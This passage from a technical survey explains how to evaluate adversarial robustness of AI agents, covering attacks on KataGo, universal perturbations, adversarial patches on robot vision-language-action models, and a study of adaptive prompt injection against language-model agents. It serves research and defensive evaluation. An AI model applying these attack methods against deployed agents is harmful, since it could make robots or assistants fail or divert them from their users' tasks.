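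A match in July 2026 shows how large that advantage is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a head start of two stones, according to the Hong Kong news report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報財經新聞, 2026). Two stones are worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to the Guangzhou newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). The best human needed a head start to win in ordinary play, while a player who knew the ring attack could give KataGo a much larger head start and still win.

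### Defences against a fresh attacker

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker could not win any of 50 games against KataGo at just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and it was again able to win, taking 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

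In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended agent. The last three columns give the attacker's win rate in per cent when the agent uses different amounts of search.

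| Defended agent | New attacker | Attacker's compute as share of agent's | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 6% | 91 | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring attack | 13% | – | 65 | 27 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring attack | 9% | – | 75 | 56 |
| After nine rounds | next attacker in the series | 26% | – | 59 | 42 |
| After nine rounds | separately trained attacker | 5% | 81 | 4 | – |
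| Vision transformer | ring attack | 467% | – | – | 78 |

All three defences made attacks harder but still failed against new attackers. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. It apparently plays as if it could then recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids this. More search largely prevents the mistake. Attackers had higher win rates against the May 2024 version of KataGo, but they were different attackers, so this is not evidence that KataGo had become weaker.

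An evaluator who tests an agent only against known attacks can overestimate its robustness. The final agent of the nine-round defence beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues then trained a separate attacker, starting from an early version that had not yet discovered the ring attack. It found another form of that attack and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, although it mostly failed at 4,096. A human can easily defend against the last attacker in the nine-round series by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring itself is captured, and against the separately trained attacker by not filling in the last empty point next to their own group.

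The transformer result rules out the convolutional network as the sole cause of the vulnerability. Most of the compute reported for that result went into training the original ring attacker. Adapting the attacker to the transformer took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer itself. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes, because an agent trained this way meets only opponents that share its blind spots. KataGo's May release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list experimental support for training transformers. Any such network would need its own test against ring attacks.

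### Measuring robustness by what an attack costs

Exploitability has a drawback as a measure for Go. A perfect player would beat every existing program, so the true worst-case win rate may be close to zero for all of them and would not separate a sturdy program from a fragile one. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose three other standards:

- Human robustness: there is no point in a losing game where an ordinarily skilled human could take over and reliably do much better.
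- Training-compute robustness: the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins at a stated rate, using no more compute per move than the agent does.
- Inference-compute robustness: how quickly the agent's win rate rises when it searches more.

None of the defended agents met the first standard, because amateurs can defend against these attacks almost every time. The second standard is the least compute needed, across all possible ways of training an attacker, to reach a stated win rate, so every successful attack gives only an upper bound on it. If the stated win rate is 50 per cent, this minimum can't exceed the compute used to train the agent, since an attacker could repeat that training and win half the games.

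### Attackers that find nothing to learn from

An attacker that loses every game receives the same reward whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. Many learning algorithms explore by adding random variation to each action separately. If a trick takes ten particular moves in a row, and random variation produces each of them one time in ten, the attacker will find the trick on average once in ten billion attempts. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) attributes existing attackers' need for so many games to this kind of exploration, often called dithering.

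The Go attackers got around the problem by starting against weak versions of KataGo, which they could sometimes beat. Their search could still stall. In the nine-round defence, the agents from rounds five, six and eight looked unusually robust because the attackers trained against them did badly, but the final attacker later beat every agent in the series, including those three.

Another option is to search for many different failures without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for game situations that the agent handles badly. It uses quality-diversity search, a method that keeps a varied collection of good solutions instead of only the best one. This could reveal several weaknesses at once, whereas a trained attacker tends to settle on the first one that lets it win.

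### Bystanders

An attacker doesn't have to be the agent's opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained attackers that take no part in the agent's task but move around in the same world. For instance, a rival company might deploy cars that cause one brand of self-driving car to crash.

The bystander does not know the agent's rewards and sees only part of the scene, so Peng and colleagues reward the bystander for two visible signs of the agent's failure, damage to the agent and delay in its task. A network with a memory estimates this reward at each step from what the bystander has seen so far. They report that the attack reduced the agents' win rates by 87 to 96 per cent on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, and by 80 and 40 per cent in two driving scenarios. On one map, training took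 2 million episodes with the estimated reward, compared with 18 million with a conventional reward.

These reductions combine two effects, since a bystander can confuse an agent or get in its way. For a related reason, Gleave and colleagues limited their study to zero-sum games. In tasks that depend on cooperation, such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable, because a careful driver cannot always avoid someone determined to cause a collision. As with attacks on the environment, an evaluator should therefore also measure how well a capable agent performs against the same bystander. Masking the agent's view of the bystander, as in the humanoid tests, would help separate the two effects.

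### Average strength and the worst case

A rating measures average results against the opponents an agent happens to meet. Suppose the agent loses a fraction δ of its games, and some strategy appears in a fraction q of them. Losses to that strategy cannot outnumber all losses, so

$$\Pr(\text{loss} \mid \text{strategy}) \le \frac{\delta}{q}$$

An agent that loses 1 per cent of its games overall can lose at most 10 per cent of its games against a strategy it meets in a tenth of them. If it meets the strategy in only one game in a thousand, it could lose every game against it and still have the same overall loss rate. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before their attack.

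As an agent gets stronger, it loses weaknesses that ordinary opponents expose. An early version of KataGo without search lost every game to a program that played random legal moves, while the later version that Wang and colleagues attacked resisted all their hand-written attacks once it used at least four visits per move. Strength can also increase the computation an attack needs. But an agent that is stronger on average can be weaker in the worst case. With 4,096 visits on each side, the original KataGo beat the agent from the nine-round defence in 66 per cent of games. Against the most successful attacker known at that level of search, however, the original won only 3 per cent of its games, while the defended agent won 41 per cent.

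## Whether one attacker works across inputs, agents and tasks

The ring attack that beat KataGo also won games against other Go programs, but far fewer of them. An attacker that kept its full strength everywhere would spare evaluators the search that they now repeat for every agent. Reuse comes at a price, however. If a single attacker ν has to serve n agents under the same limits, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi_i \circ \nu) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\nu_i \in \mathcal{N}} J(\pi_i \circ \nu_i)$$

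because no agent can score lower against ν than against its own strongest attacker. The two sides are equal only if ν is a strongest attacker against every one of the agents. An attacker that has to serve several tasks, or to use the same perturbation at every step, faces a similar restriction.

### One perturbation for every input

Kalra, Patil and colleagues attack robot policies that learn by behaviour cloning, which means imitating recorded demonstrations. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, they write the search for a single pattern δ as

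$$\max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty} \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(s + \delta),\, a\big)\Big]$$

Here 𝒟 is a set of recorded observations with the demonstrator's actions, and 𝓛 is the policy's training loss, which grows as its output departs from those actions. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Add δ to each recorded observation and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
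3. Sum these gradients over the whole recording.
4. Move every number in δ a small step in the direction given by the sign of its sum, and clip it to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Gradients from different observations cancel where they point in opposite directions, so δ keeps only what the observations have in common. If the network computed a weighted sum of its inputs, the gradient would be the same everywhere and one pattern would be best for every observation. The search needs no simulator or reward and, like the one-step attacks, does not plan.

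In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and colleagues fit such patterns to Atari agents. They record one episode, keep the observations in which the choice of action matters most, and adjust the pattern until it changes the agent's action in 95 per cent of them. For a deep Q-network playing Pong, this takes about 36 seconds. Adding the pattern to an observation takes 0.027 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 milliseconds for computing a new FGSM perturbation.

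They conclude that FGSM is too slow to use in real time, since the agent needs only 0.4 milliseconds to choose an action. But the agent acts only every 67 milliseconds, so FGSM would easily fit in that interval if the attacker could briefly delay each frame. A more solid advantage of the fixed pattern is that the attacker doesn't have to read the observation or run the agent's network during the episode.

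At a budget of 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels, the fixed patterns ruined the agent's play in eight of nine combinations of game and training algorithm. Random noise of the same size did little harm. At smaller budgets FGSM was usually stronger, as expected. On the Walker robot, however, a fixed pattern did more damage than FGSM at budgets of 0.12 and above. An attacker that can change its pattern at every step can also keep it the same, so FGSM must have missed stronger attacks there.

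A fixed pattern can also defeat a defence that withstands FGSM. Visual Foresight predicts each frame from earlier ones and acts on the prediction when the observed frame would lead to a very different choice. With this defence, the Pong agent scored a perfect 21 under FGSM at a budget of 0.01, but 0.7 under one of Tekgul and colleagues' fixed patterns and −21 under another. The earlier frames carry the same pattern as the current one, so the prediction may contain it too.

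Kalra and colleagues allowed a larger budget, 16 grey levels, and tested five behaviour-cloning algorithms on three tasks for a robot arm. On the two harder tasks, the attack cut the success rate of every policy that normally worked to 5 per cent or less. Results varied much more on Lift, where the arm only has to pick up a cube. One algorithm, IBC, dropped only from 76 to 69 per cent, but it hardly ever completed the other two tasks even without an attack, so only Lift provides evidence of its robustness.

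The fixed pattern works less reliably against agents with memory. Wang and colleagues compared six attacks on DreamerV3 at the same budget of 24 grey levels. The table gives average scores over five episodes.

| Attack | Walking robot | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 952 | 21 |
| Maximal action difference | 935 | 7 |
| Illusory attack | 795 | 16 |
| PA-AD | 787 | 17 |
| DAPGD | 773 | 19 |
| One fixed pattern | 731 | 18 |
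| CIVA | 704 | 3 |

On the walking robot, the fixed pattern did more damage than four attacks that compute a new perturbation for every frame. Wang and colleagues argue that the agent's running summary of past images smooths out perturbations that keep changing. A constant pattern would avoid this because it always pushes the same way. The same kind of pattern did little harm in Pong, perhaps because which move is wrong depends on where the ball is. The maximal action difference attack was the weakest on the walking robot but the second strongest in Pong. An evaluator who picked an attack based on one of these tasks would have chosen badly for the other.

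CIVA, the attack Wang and colleagues propose, is a compromise between a fixed pattern and a free choice of every pixel. It first records 600 perturbations that lower the agent's own value estimate, and extracts the 32 patterns that best summarise them. During play, it chooses only how to mix these patterns, and smooths the mixture over time. The attack was weaker when the attacker could choose all 12,288 pixel values, which left the walking agent with 832 points, and when it mixed 32 random patterns, which left the agent with 887. The restriction helps because it makes the search easier, but only if the patterns come from the agent under attack.

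### From one agent to another

A simplified case shows why an attack may not carry over. Suppose that two agents each compute a weighted sum of their inputs, with weights of equal size but different signs. The best pattern against agent A raises or lowers each input according to the signs of A's weights. If agent B's signs match A's on a fraction q of the inputs, the pattern moves B's output by

$$2q - 1$$

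times the largest possible amount. With q = 0.75 the attack keeps half its effect, and with q = 0.5 it keeps none. For two unrelated agents with the 28,224 inputs of an Atari observation, the effect that remains by chance is typically about 0.6 per cent of the maximum, no more than random noise of the same size would have. An attack on images that transfers well is therefore evidence that the two agents share sensitivities.

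Huang and colleagues found in 2017 that perturbations computed on one Atari agent also worked against another agent that played the same game. The attack was strongest when computed on the target's own network, weaker when computed on an agent trained separately with the same algorithm, and weaker still when the algorithm differed, though even then it lowered the score significantly in most games.

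Attacks that changed a few pixels by a large amount were an exception, and lost almost none of their effect when transferred between algorithms. In one Pong example, the best attack of this kind draws a false ball below the real one. Any agent that has learned to follow the ball might react to the false ball, whatever its weights, which would explain the transfer.

Kalra and colleagues ran the same kind of test on behaviour cloning policies, using fixed patterns. The table gives percentage success rates on Square, a task where the arm must fit a square nut over a rod. Each column is a policy under attack, and each row is the source of the pattern. Vanilla BC maps an image directly to an action, LSTM-GMM adds a memory, IBC scores many candidate actions, Diffusion Policy refines random noise into a sequence of actions, and VQ-BET chooses from a learned vocabulary of movements.

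| Source of the pattern | Vanilla BC | LSTM-GMM | Diffusion Policy | VQ-BET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50 | 51 | 96 | 59 |
| Random noise | 64 | 41 | 96 | 68 |
| A Vanilla BC policy | 7 | 4 | 93 | 47 |
| An LSTM-GMM policy | 47 | 0 | 89 | 41 |
| An IBC policy | 63 | 1 | 90 | 41 |
| A Diffusion Policy | 4 | 0 | 12 | 22 |
| A VQ-BET policy | 43 | 1 | 87 | 10 |
| The policy under attack | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

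Patterns made for the other four algorithms left Diffusion Policy with success rates of 87 to 93 per cent, close to its rate without an attack. A pattern made for a separately trained Diffusion Policy cut this to 12 per cent, and one made for the policy itself cut it to 1 per cent. Patterns made for Diffusion Policy transferred well in the opposite direction, cutting Vanilla BC's success rate to 4 per cent and VQ-BET's to 22 per cent. An evaluator who saw only the result for Vanilla BC could wrongly assume that transfer works both ways.

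An attack pattern may not transfer even between policies trained with the same algorithm. On Lift, VQ-BET succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time under every pattern made for another policy, including other VQ-BET policies. Under a pattern made for the policy being attacked, the success rate was 41 per cent. All five algorithms use the same type of image encoder, which may explain some of the transfer that does occur, but Kalra and colleagues do not settle the cause.

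### Swapping attackers between training runs

An agent is sometimes more vulnerable to an attacker trained with another agent than to the one it trained with. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, trained simulated robots together with an attacker that adds its own action, up to a quarter of the agent's maximum, to the agent's action. They repeated the training from different random starting points and then swapped the attackers between runs. Each agent did well against the attacker it had trained with and very badly against the attackers from other runs.

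The agent had adapted to one opponent. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot walking east in a wind that may blow from the north or the south. Suppose leaning north earns 10 in a north wind and 0 in a south wind, while careful walking earns 6 in either. An agent that trains only against a north wind learns to lean and scores 10 in training, but its worst-case score, in a south wind, is 0. If each wind blows in half of the training episodes, leaning averages 5 and careful walking 6, so the agent learns to walk carefully.

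Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained other agents against three attackers, drawing one at random for each episode. These agents were robust to the attackers from all the other runs. They acknowledge that part of the improvement could be illusory, because the three attackers may be weaker. They also average the results over the three attackers from each run, which can hide one that does great damage.

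They also tested the agents after changing the friction and mass of the simulated robots. On the held-out tests, Hopper's average return was 472 after ordinary training, 913 after training with one attacker and 1,598 with three. The gain from one attacker to three was much smaller on HalfCheetah (5,664 to 6,046) and Ant (3,206 to 3,272). These results support the claim that the agents became more robust, at least on Hopper, but the disturbances differ from those in the swap test. The swapped attackers had trained against other agents, so a new attacker trained against one of the frozen agents could still do more harm.

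Training on a mixture of attackers can favour the agent with the worse minimum. In the wind example, this would happen if careful walking earned only 4, because leaning would still have the higher average.

### From one task to another

Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether a perturbation can carry over between Atari games. Korkmaz took a single random frame from one game, computed a small change that altered the agent's action on that frame, and added the same change to every frame of a different game. The table gives the percentage of the attainable score that each attack removed, averaged over ten episodes. The random noise has the same 2-norm as the attacks.

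| Game | New change for each frame | One change, same game | One change, another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 65 | 76 | 50 | 8 |
| RoadRunner | 82 | 96 | 82 | 3 |
| JamesBond | 10 | 61 | 91 | 4 |
| CrazyClimber | 75 | 98 | 99 | 5 |
| TimePilot | 82 | 52 | 31 | 3 |
| Pong | 100 | 100 | 95 | 5 |

In four of the six games, a single change from the same game, applied to every frame, did more harm than a new change for each frame. In JamesBond, the single change kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles, while the new changes pushed it towards a different action each time. A fixed pattern can therefore produce the sustained pressure that a one-step attack lacks, without any planning.

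The strong transfer between games depends on how the attacker computes the change. The results in the table come from a method that favours changing few pixels. With another standard method, changes from a different game did no more harm than random noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, but they still removed more than 90 per cent of the score in RoadRunner and Pong.

Korkmaz also applied changes computed for ordinary agents to agents trained to resist attacks. A change computed in CrazyClimber reduced such an agent's score by 55 per cent in RoadRunner and 66 per cent in Pong. Korkmaz attributes this shared weakness to the games, arguing that they contain features that are useful to an agent but easy to disturb. However, the agents also had closely related training algorithms and similar networks, which could explain the weakness instead.

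Newer work looks for shared weaknesses in vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, optimised a square patch covering 5 per cent of the image, using only a model called OpenVLA. Their attack, UPA-RFAS, tries to change the model's internal image features z as much as possible. It assumes that another model's features are roughly a linear function of these, with matrix A. The change in the other model's features then satisfies

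$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2 - \varepsilon_E$$

where σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A can stretch a vector, and ε_E limits the error of the linear approximation. The bound guarantees nothing if that factor is close to zero or the error is large. The table gives average success rates in per cent over four groups of simulated tasks, for patches made with a model trained on only one of the groups.

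| Patch | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 98.3 | 92.0 |
| UADA₁, an earlier attack | 0.2 | 41.3 | 88.5 |
| UPA-RFAS | 0.5 | 5.8 | 86.0 |

Both patches disable OpenVLA on all four groups, so one patch can work across many tasks. Only UPA-RFAS almost completely disables OpenVLA-OFT, a descendant of OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning method. Neither patch has much effect on π0, which has a different architecture and different training data, and the 2.5-point gap between them on that model is about one standard error. Testing on OpenVLA alone would have put UADA₁ slightly ahead and would not have shown the large difference in transfer to OpenVLA-OFT.

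π0's score is no evidence that its family of models resists such attacks, because the patches were made without it. *UniTexture* (2026) describes a texture for the surface of an object, optimised over many tasks at once, that lowers the success rate of the related model π0.5 when the attacker uses that model's own network. The texture also keeps some effect on other groups of tasks and other models. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) takes yet another route, with a patch that draws the model's attention away from the robot's own arm.

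Defences provide further evidence that tasks share weaknesses. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to resist patches on one group of tasks, then added the resulting weight changes to a policy for another group. This raised the second policy's success rate under patches on both cameras from 22 to 87 per cent. The protected policy still succeeded 73 per cent of the time when they made new patches for it.

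### What a borrowed attack can prove

Like any other allowed attacker, one made for agent A gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return of agent B. A low score therefore proves that B is weak, but a high score is little evidence that B is robust, because the attacker may exploit a weakness that B lacks. The test takes only a few episodes and needs no new search or access to B's network.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured how much testing a policy with an attack made for another policy can understate its vulnerability. The table gives the policies' success rates in per cent on LIBERO-Long, a set of many-step tasks, with patches on both cameras.

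| Policy | Patches made for the original policy | Patches made for the policy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Trained on these tasks to resist patches | 85.2 | 43.8 |
| Protected by weight changes from other tasks | 79.4 | 46.6 |

With the borrowed patches, both defences appear to solve most of the problem, and the policy trained on these tasks is clearly ahead. Success rates fall by at least 33 percentage points with new patches, and the other defence then leads by 2.8 points, a difference that could be chance.

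Making new patches with the same method still leaves other kinds of attack untested. On another group of tasks, Zhang and colleagues tested an OpenVLA policy trained against their main patch attack. The policy succeeded 60 per cent of the time under that attack and 3 per cent of the time under a different attack that disrupts the model's attention.

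## How to design the evaluation

A robustness score depends on which attackers the evaluator tried, so most of the work is finding strong ones. The steps below are in the order an evaluator would take them.

### Freeze the agent as it will run

The agent under test is everything between the sensors and the action. It includes the network's weights, the statistics used to normalise observations, any memory, any filter on observations, and the rule that turns the network's output into an action. If any of these parts keeps adapting across episodes, each attacker faces a different agent. For example, if the running mean of each input keeps updating during the test, an attacker can shift the mean as well as the observation.

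*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) measures how much of an agent's robustness comes from the action rule alone. The agent tracks the possible true states consistent with its observations and actions so far. For each action, it finds the lowest value over those states, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. The original method also uses this worst-case reasoning to compute the training targets from which the agent learns its action values. Venkatesh and colleagues trained some agents with worst-case targets and others with ordinary ones. They then tested each set of learned values under both the worst-case rule and the ordinary rule, which takes the action with the highest value for the reported state.

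In the first task, the agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid, with a reward of −1 for each step, +10 for gold and −10 for a bomb. The attacker can report a neighbouring cell as the agent's position, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The second task is a similar grid with continuous positions and a limit of 100 steps. The table gives average returns. For the first task, each agent's score is its lowest return across 21 learned attackers and no attack.

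| Training target | Rule at test time | Small grid, lowest of 22 | Continuous grid, learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Worst-case | −744 | −0.1 |
| Worst-case | Ordinary | −976 | −15.1 |
| Ordinary | Worst-case | −848 | 2.3 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | −950 | −17.6 |

On the continuous grid, the worst-case rule adds 15 to 20 points however the agent learned its values, and the worst-case target adds nothing measurable. These averages cover only five training runs. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the test-time rule on the small grid too, but the averages there are less clear. If both parts start as the ordinary version, switching the rule adds 102 points to the return, and then switching the target adds another 104. Switching the target first lowers the return by 25 points, and then switching the rule adds 231. Much of the gain therefore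 requires both changes. Their conclusion rests more on how often each change helped. The worst-case rule beat the ordinary one in 90 per cent of 500 runs with one set of values and 76 per cent with the other, while the worst-case target helped in 65 per cent.

The clearest evidence comes from CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps. Venkatesh and colleagues took ordinarily trained networks and changed only the action rule. Under random noise, the networks averaged 291 steps with the ordinary rule and the full 500 with the worst-case rule. If an agent is deployed with the worst-case rule, an evaluator who loads its weights but uses the ordinary rule is measuring a different agent. Likewise, an operator who drops the worst-case rule after the evaluation is running a different agent from the one tested. Operators may be tempted to do this because the rule made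 each decision between 2 and 34 times slower.

Test-time defences can also do harm. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested filters that clean up observations before they reach the network. Without a filter, one simulated driving agent kept its full return under all three attacks. With a filter that replaces suspicious observations with the last one it accepted, the agent kept only about 16 per cent. The evaluator therefore needs the ordinary return of the complete agent, including any filter, and not just that of its network.

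### Fix the limits and test several budgets

The evaluator should write down the threat model before the search begins, so that nobody can adjust the limits after seeing which ones make the agent look more robust. The threat model should include several budgets, because a comparison at one budget may not hold at another.

Andam and colleagues, for example, propose a defence called Advis. It uses importance sampling to estimate the agent's worst-case return from ordinary training episodes, and trains the agent to raise that return. They compared Advis with two earlier defences, RADIAL and SA-Reg, which is the penalty that SA-PPO places on changes of action. The table gives the lowest return under Robust Sarsa, the attack guided by learned action values.

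| Task and defence | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Advis | 2,006 | 1,613 | 1,116 |
| Hopper, SA-Reg | 1,366 | 1,363 | 1,079 |
| Hopper, RADIAL | 1,004 | 859 | 820 |
| Walker, Advis | 3,190 | 1,936 | 910 |
| Walker, SA-Reg | 803 | 410 | 107 |
| Walker, RADIAL | 543 | 542 | 476 |

On Hopper, Advis's lead over SA-Reg shrinks from 640 points at the smallest budget to 37 at the largest. On Walker, where the usual budget is 0.05, doubling the budget cuts the Advis agent's return by more than two thirds. Someone unsure how large real disturbances will be can learn more from these curves than from any one column.

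As with the other limits, an attacker found at a small budget is also allowed at every larger one, so the evaluator should rerun it at those budgets and include each result in the minimum for that budget.

Mohan and colleagues compress the curve into one number, the area under it divided by the area the agent would have with no attack:

$$A = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}\, J(0)} \int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} J(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon$$

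Here J(ε) is the return under attack at budget ε. The score is convenient for ranking many combinations of agent and defence, but it can hide a collapse in return. An agent that keeps its full return up to ε = 0.025 and then declines steadily to zero at 0.05 scores 0.75. A second agent that loses a quarter of its return at the smallest budget and nothing more after that scores almost the same, but it still has 75 per cent of its return at the full budget, where the first agent has none.

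### Train the attackers against this agent

The finding that attacker settings often fail to carry over between agents comes from an experiment by Andam and colleagues. They trained agents with six defences, then trained PA-AD attackers against each agent with the same 432 combinations of settings, such as learning rates. For each agent they listed the 5 per cent of settings that did the most damage, about 22 in all. They compared any two lists A and B by their Jaccard similarity,

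$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Two lists of 22 that share 11 settings have a similarity of 0.33. The similarities were low.

Part of the mismatch may be due to chance. Training an attacker twice with the same settings can produce attackers of different strength, so two lists for the same agent would also differ. Comparing those two lists would show how much of the mismatch comes from chance rather than from the defence. Whatever the cause, the evaluator has to repeat the tuning for each agent.

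The attacker must also take the agent's defence into account. In the RoAd-RL benchmark, the attack computes its perturbation from the policy network, and a filter that serves as the defence then alters the perturbed observation. The attack has no information about the filter, so it can't choose a perturbation that survives the filtering. Mohan and colleagues report that averaging the last three observations raised one agent's score under attack from 0.59 to 0.75. An attacker that expected the averaging could push three consecutive observations in the same direction, but the benchmark doesn't test the agent against such an attacker.

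Venkatesh and colleagues measured how large this kind of error can be. On the small grid, they first trained attackers that saw the agent's true position but not its list of possible positions. The agent with worst-case training and the worst-case rule had an average return of −159 against these attackers. When new attackers could also see the list, its average return fell to −435.

Researchers who test language models draw a similar distinction between static attacks, written in advance, and adaptive ones. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which text is planted in a document or web page to divert an agent from its user's task. The paper distinguishes two senses of "adaptive". An attacker may design the attack around a known defence, or may keep revising it after seeing how the agent responds. Earlier studies had reported success rates near zero for static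 attacks on agents trained to resist injection. When a search could revise its attempts up to about 250 times per task, it succeeded in 12.5 per cent of cases against one of these earlier defences and 30 per cent against another. Against the paper's own defence, the highest rate was 10 per cent. The test used only 40 pairs of tasks, so the true rate behind the 30 per cent could be about 18 to 45 per cent. The searches also had no instructions aimed at the new defence, so they were adaptive only in the second sense.

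### Vary the kind of attack, the settings and the seeds

Andam and colleagues ran the largest search so far on the locomotion tasks, with 2,328 learned attackers per agent, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. They used three kinds of attack and trained each combination of settings with three random seeds.

| Attack | Settings | Attackers | Training steps per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
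| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 0.2 or 1 million |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 2 million |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 2 million |

They attacked six defences on three tasks. The next table gives the lowest return for each, with the attack that produced it. SA-ATLA trains the agent in alternation with an SA-RL attacker, and PA-ATLA does the same with a PA-AD attacker.

| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
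|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 3,796 (Robust Sarsa) | 1,129 (SA-RL) | 401 (SA-RL) |
| RADIAL | 4,028 (Robust Sarsa) | 859 (Robust Sarsa) | 543 (Robust Sarsa) |
| SA-ATLA | 343 (SA-RL) | 869 (Robust Sarsa) | 222 (Robust Sarsa) |
| PA-ATLA | 1,934 (SA-RL) | 615 (Robust Sarsa) | 1,624 (Robust Sarsa) |
| WocaR | −89 (SA-RL) | 596 (Robust Sarsa) | 185 (Robust Sarsa) |
| Advis | 4,111 (PA-AD) | 1,569 (SA-RL) | 2,155 (SA-RL) |

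Robust Sarsa did the most damage in 10 of the 18 cases, SA-RL in 7 and PA-AD in 1. Several margins are too small to mean much. SA-Reg's return on HalfCheetah was 3,795.7 under Robust Sarsa and 3,796.9 under PA-AD, and PA-AD won its one case by 8 points.

Unlike SA-RL and PA-AD, Robust Sarsa has no proof of optimality, and it used the fewest attackers and the least training for each. It still often came first, so the searches for the "optimal" attackers regularly stopped short of the optimum.

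Using several kinds of attack matters because leaving one out can make an agent look much more robust than it is. Without Robust Sarsa, the PA-ATLA agent's return on Walker would have been 3,737 instead of 1,624, and PA-ATLA would have ranked well above Advis on that task instead of below it. Leaving out PA-AD would have changed only one of the 18 returns, raising it by 8 points, even though PA-AD accounts for more than half of the attackers. This does not show that PA-AD is dispensable, because the 18 cases do not include Ant or any task with images, where its smaller search has helped it most.

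An attacker's results can depend on random seeds as well as settings. Venkatesh and colleagues trained three attackers against ordinary agents on the small grid, changing only the random seeds of the attacker and the agent it trained on. The three attackers' average results had a standard deviation of 158 points, so testing with only one of them could have greatly overstated or understated robustness.

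### How long to search

The full test of six defences took Andam and colleagues about 8,292 CPU-hours per task, or roughly 1,400 hours per defence and 36 minutes per attacker. It would take a 64-core machine more than five days. This excludes training the defended agents and choosing their settings.

Random search may take less compute than grid search, which tries every combination of settings. Andam and colleagues compared the two for Robust Sarsa against agents trained with PA-ATLA, using random searches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings. No random search found a stronger attack than the grid did, but the larger ones found attacks nearly as strong. The comparison does not show that grid search is the better method, because the grid had 144 settings and the largest random search had only 56. It also covers only one attack and one defence.

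The arithmetic of rare failures also helps the evaluator choose how many settings to draw. If 5 per cent of settings produce a strong enough attacker, 14 draws have about a 50 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and 56 draws have a 94 per cent chance. If only one setting in a thousand does, 56 draws will almost certainly miss them all.

The evaluator can also record how the lowest return changes as attackers accumulate. If settings and seeds are random, the strongest attacker is equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence, so doubling the number of attackers has a 50 per cent chance of finding a stronger one. A random 200 of the 2,328 attackers would have had about a 9 per cent chance of including the strongest. Because a new minimum is unsurprising at any stage, the size of the improvement is more informative. If each doubling still finds much lower returns, the search has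 not gone on long enough.

A stopping rule of this kind cannot account for an attack that the evaluator never tried. Training more PA-AD attackers would not have revealed how weak PA-ATLA was on Walker if none of them could find the attack that Robust Sarsa found.

### Check that the search worked

A high return under attack can mean either that the agent is robust or that the attack was faulty. A few quick checks help distinguish the two.

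An agent can appear robust because the attacker never learned to attack. On CartPole, Venkatesh and colleagues trained an attacker whose only reward was the reduction in the agent's return. Against the agent with the worst-case rule, the attacker never ended an episode in four of five runs, so it had no signal to learn from. They treat those results as uninformative rather than as evidence of robustness. They then rewarded the attacker for every increase in the pole's tilt and the cart's distance from the centre. In one run, the agent's score fell from 500 under the first attacker to 100 under the second. In two others, the new attacker still never ended an episode.

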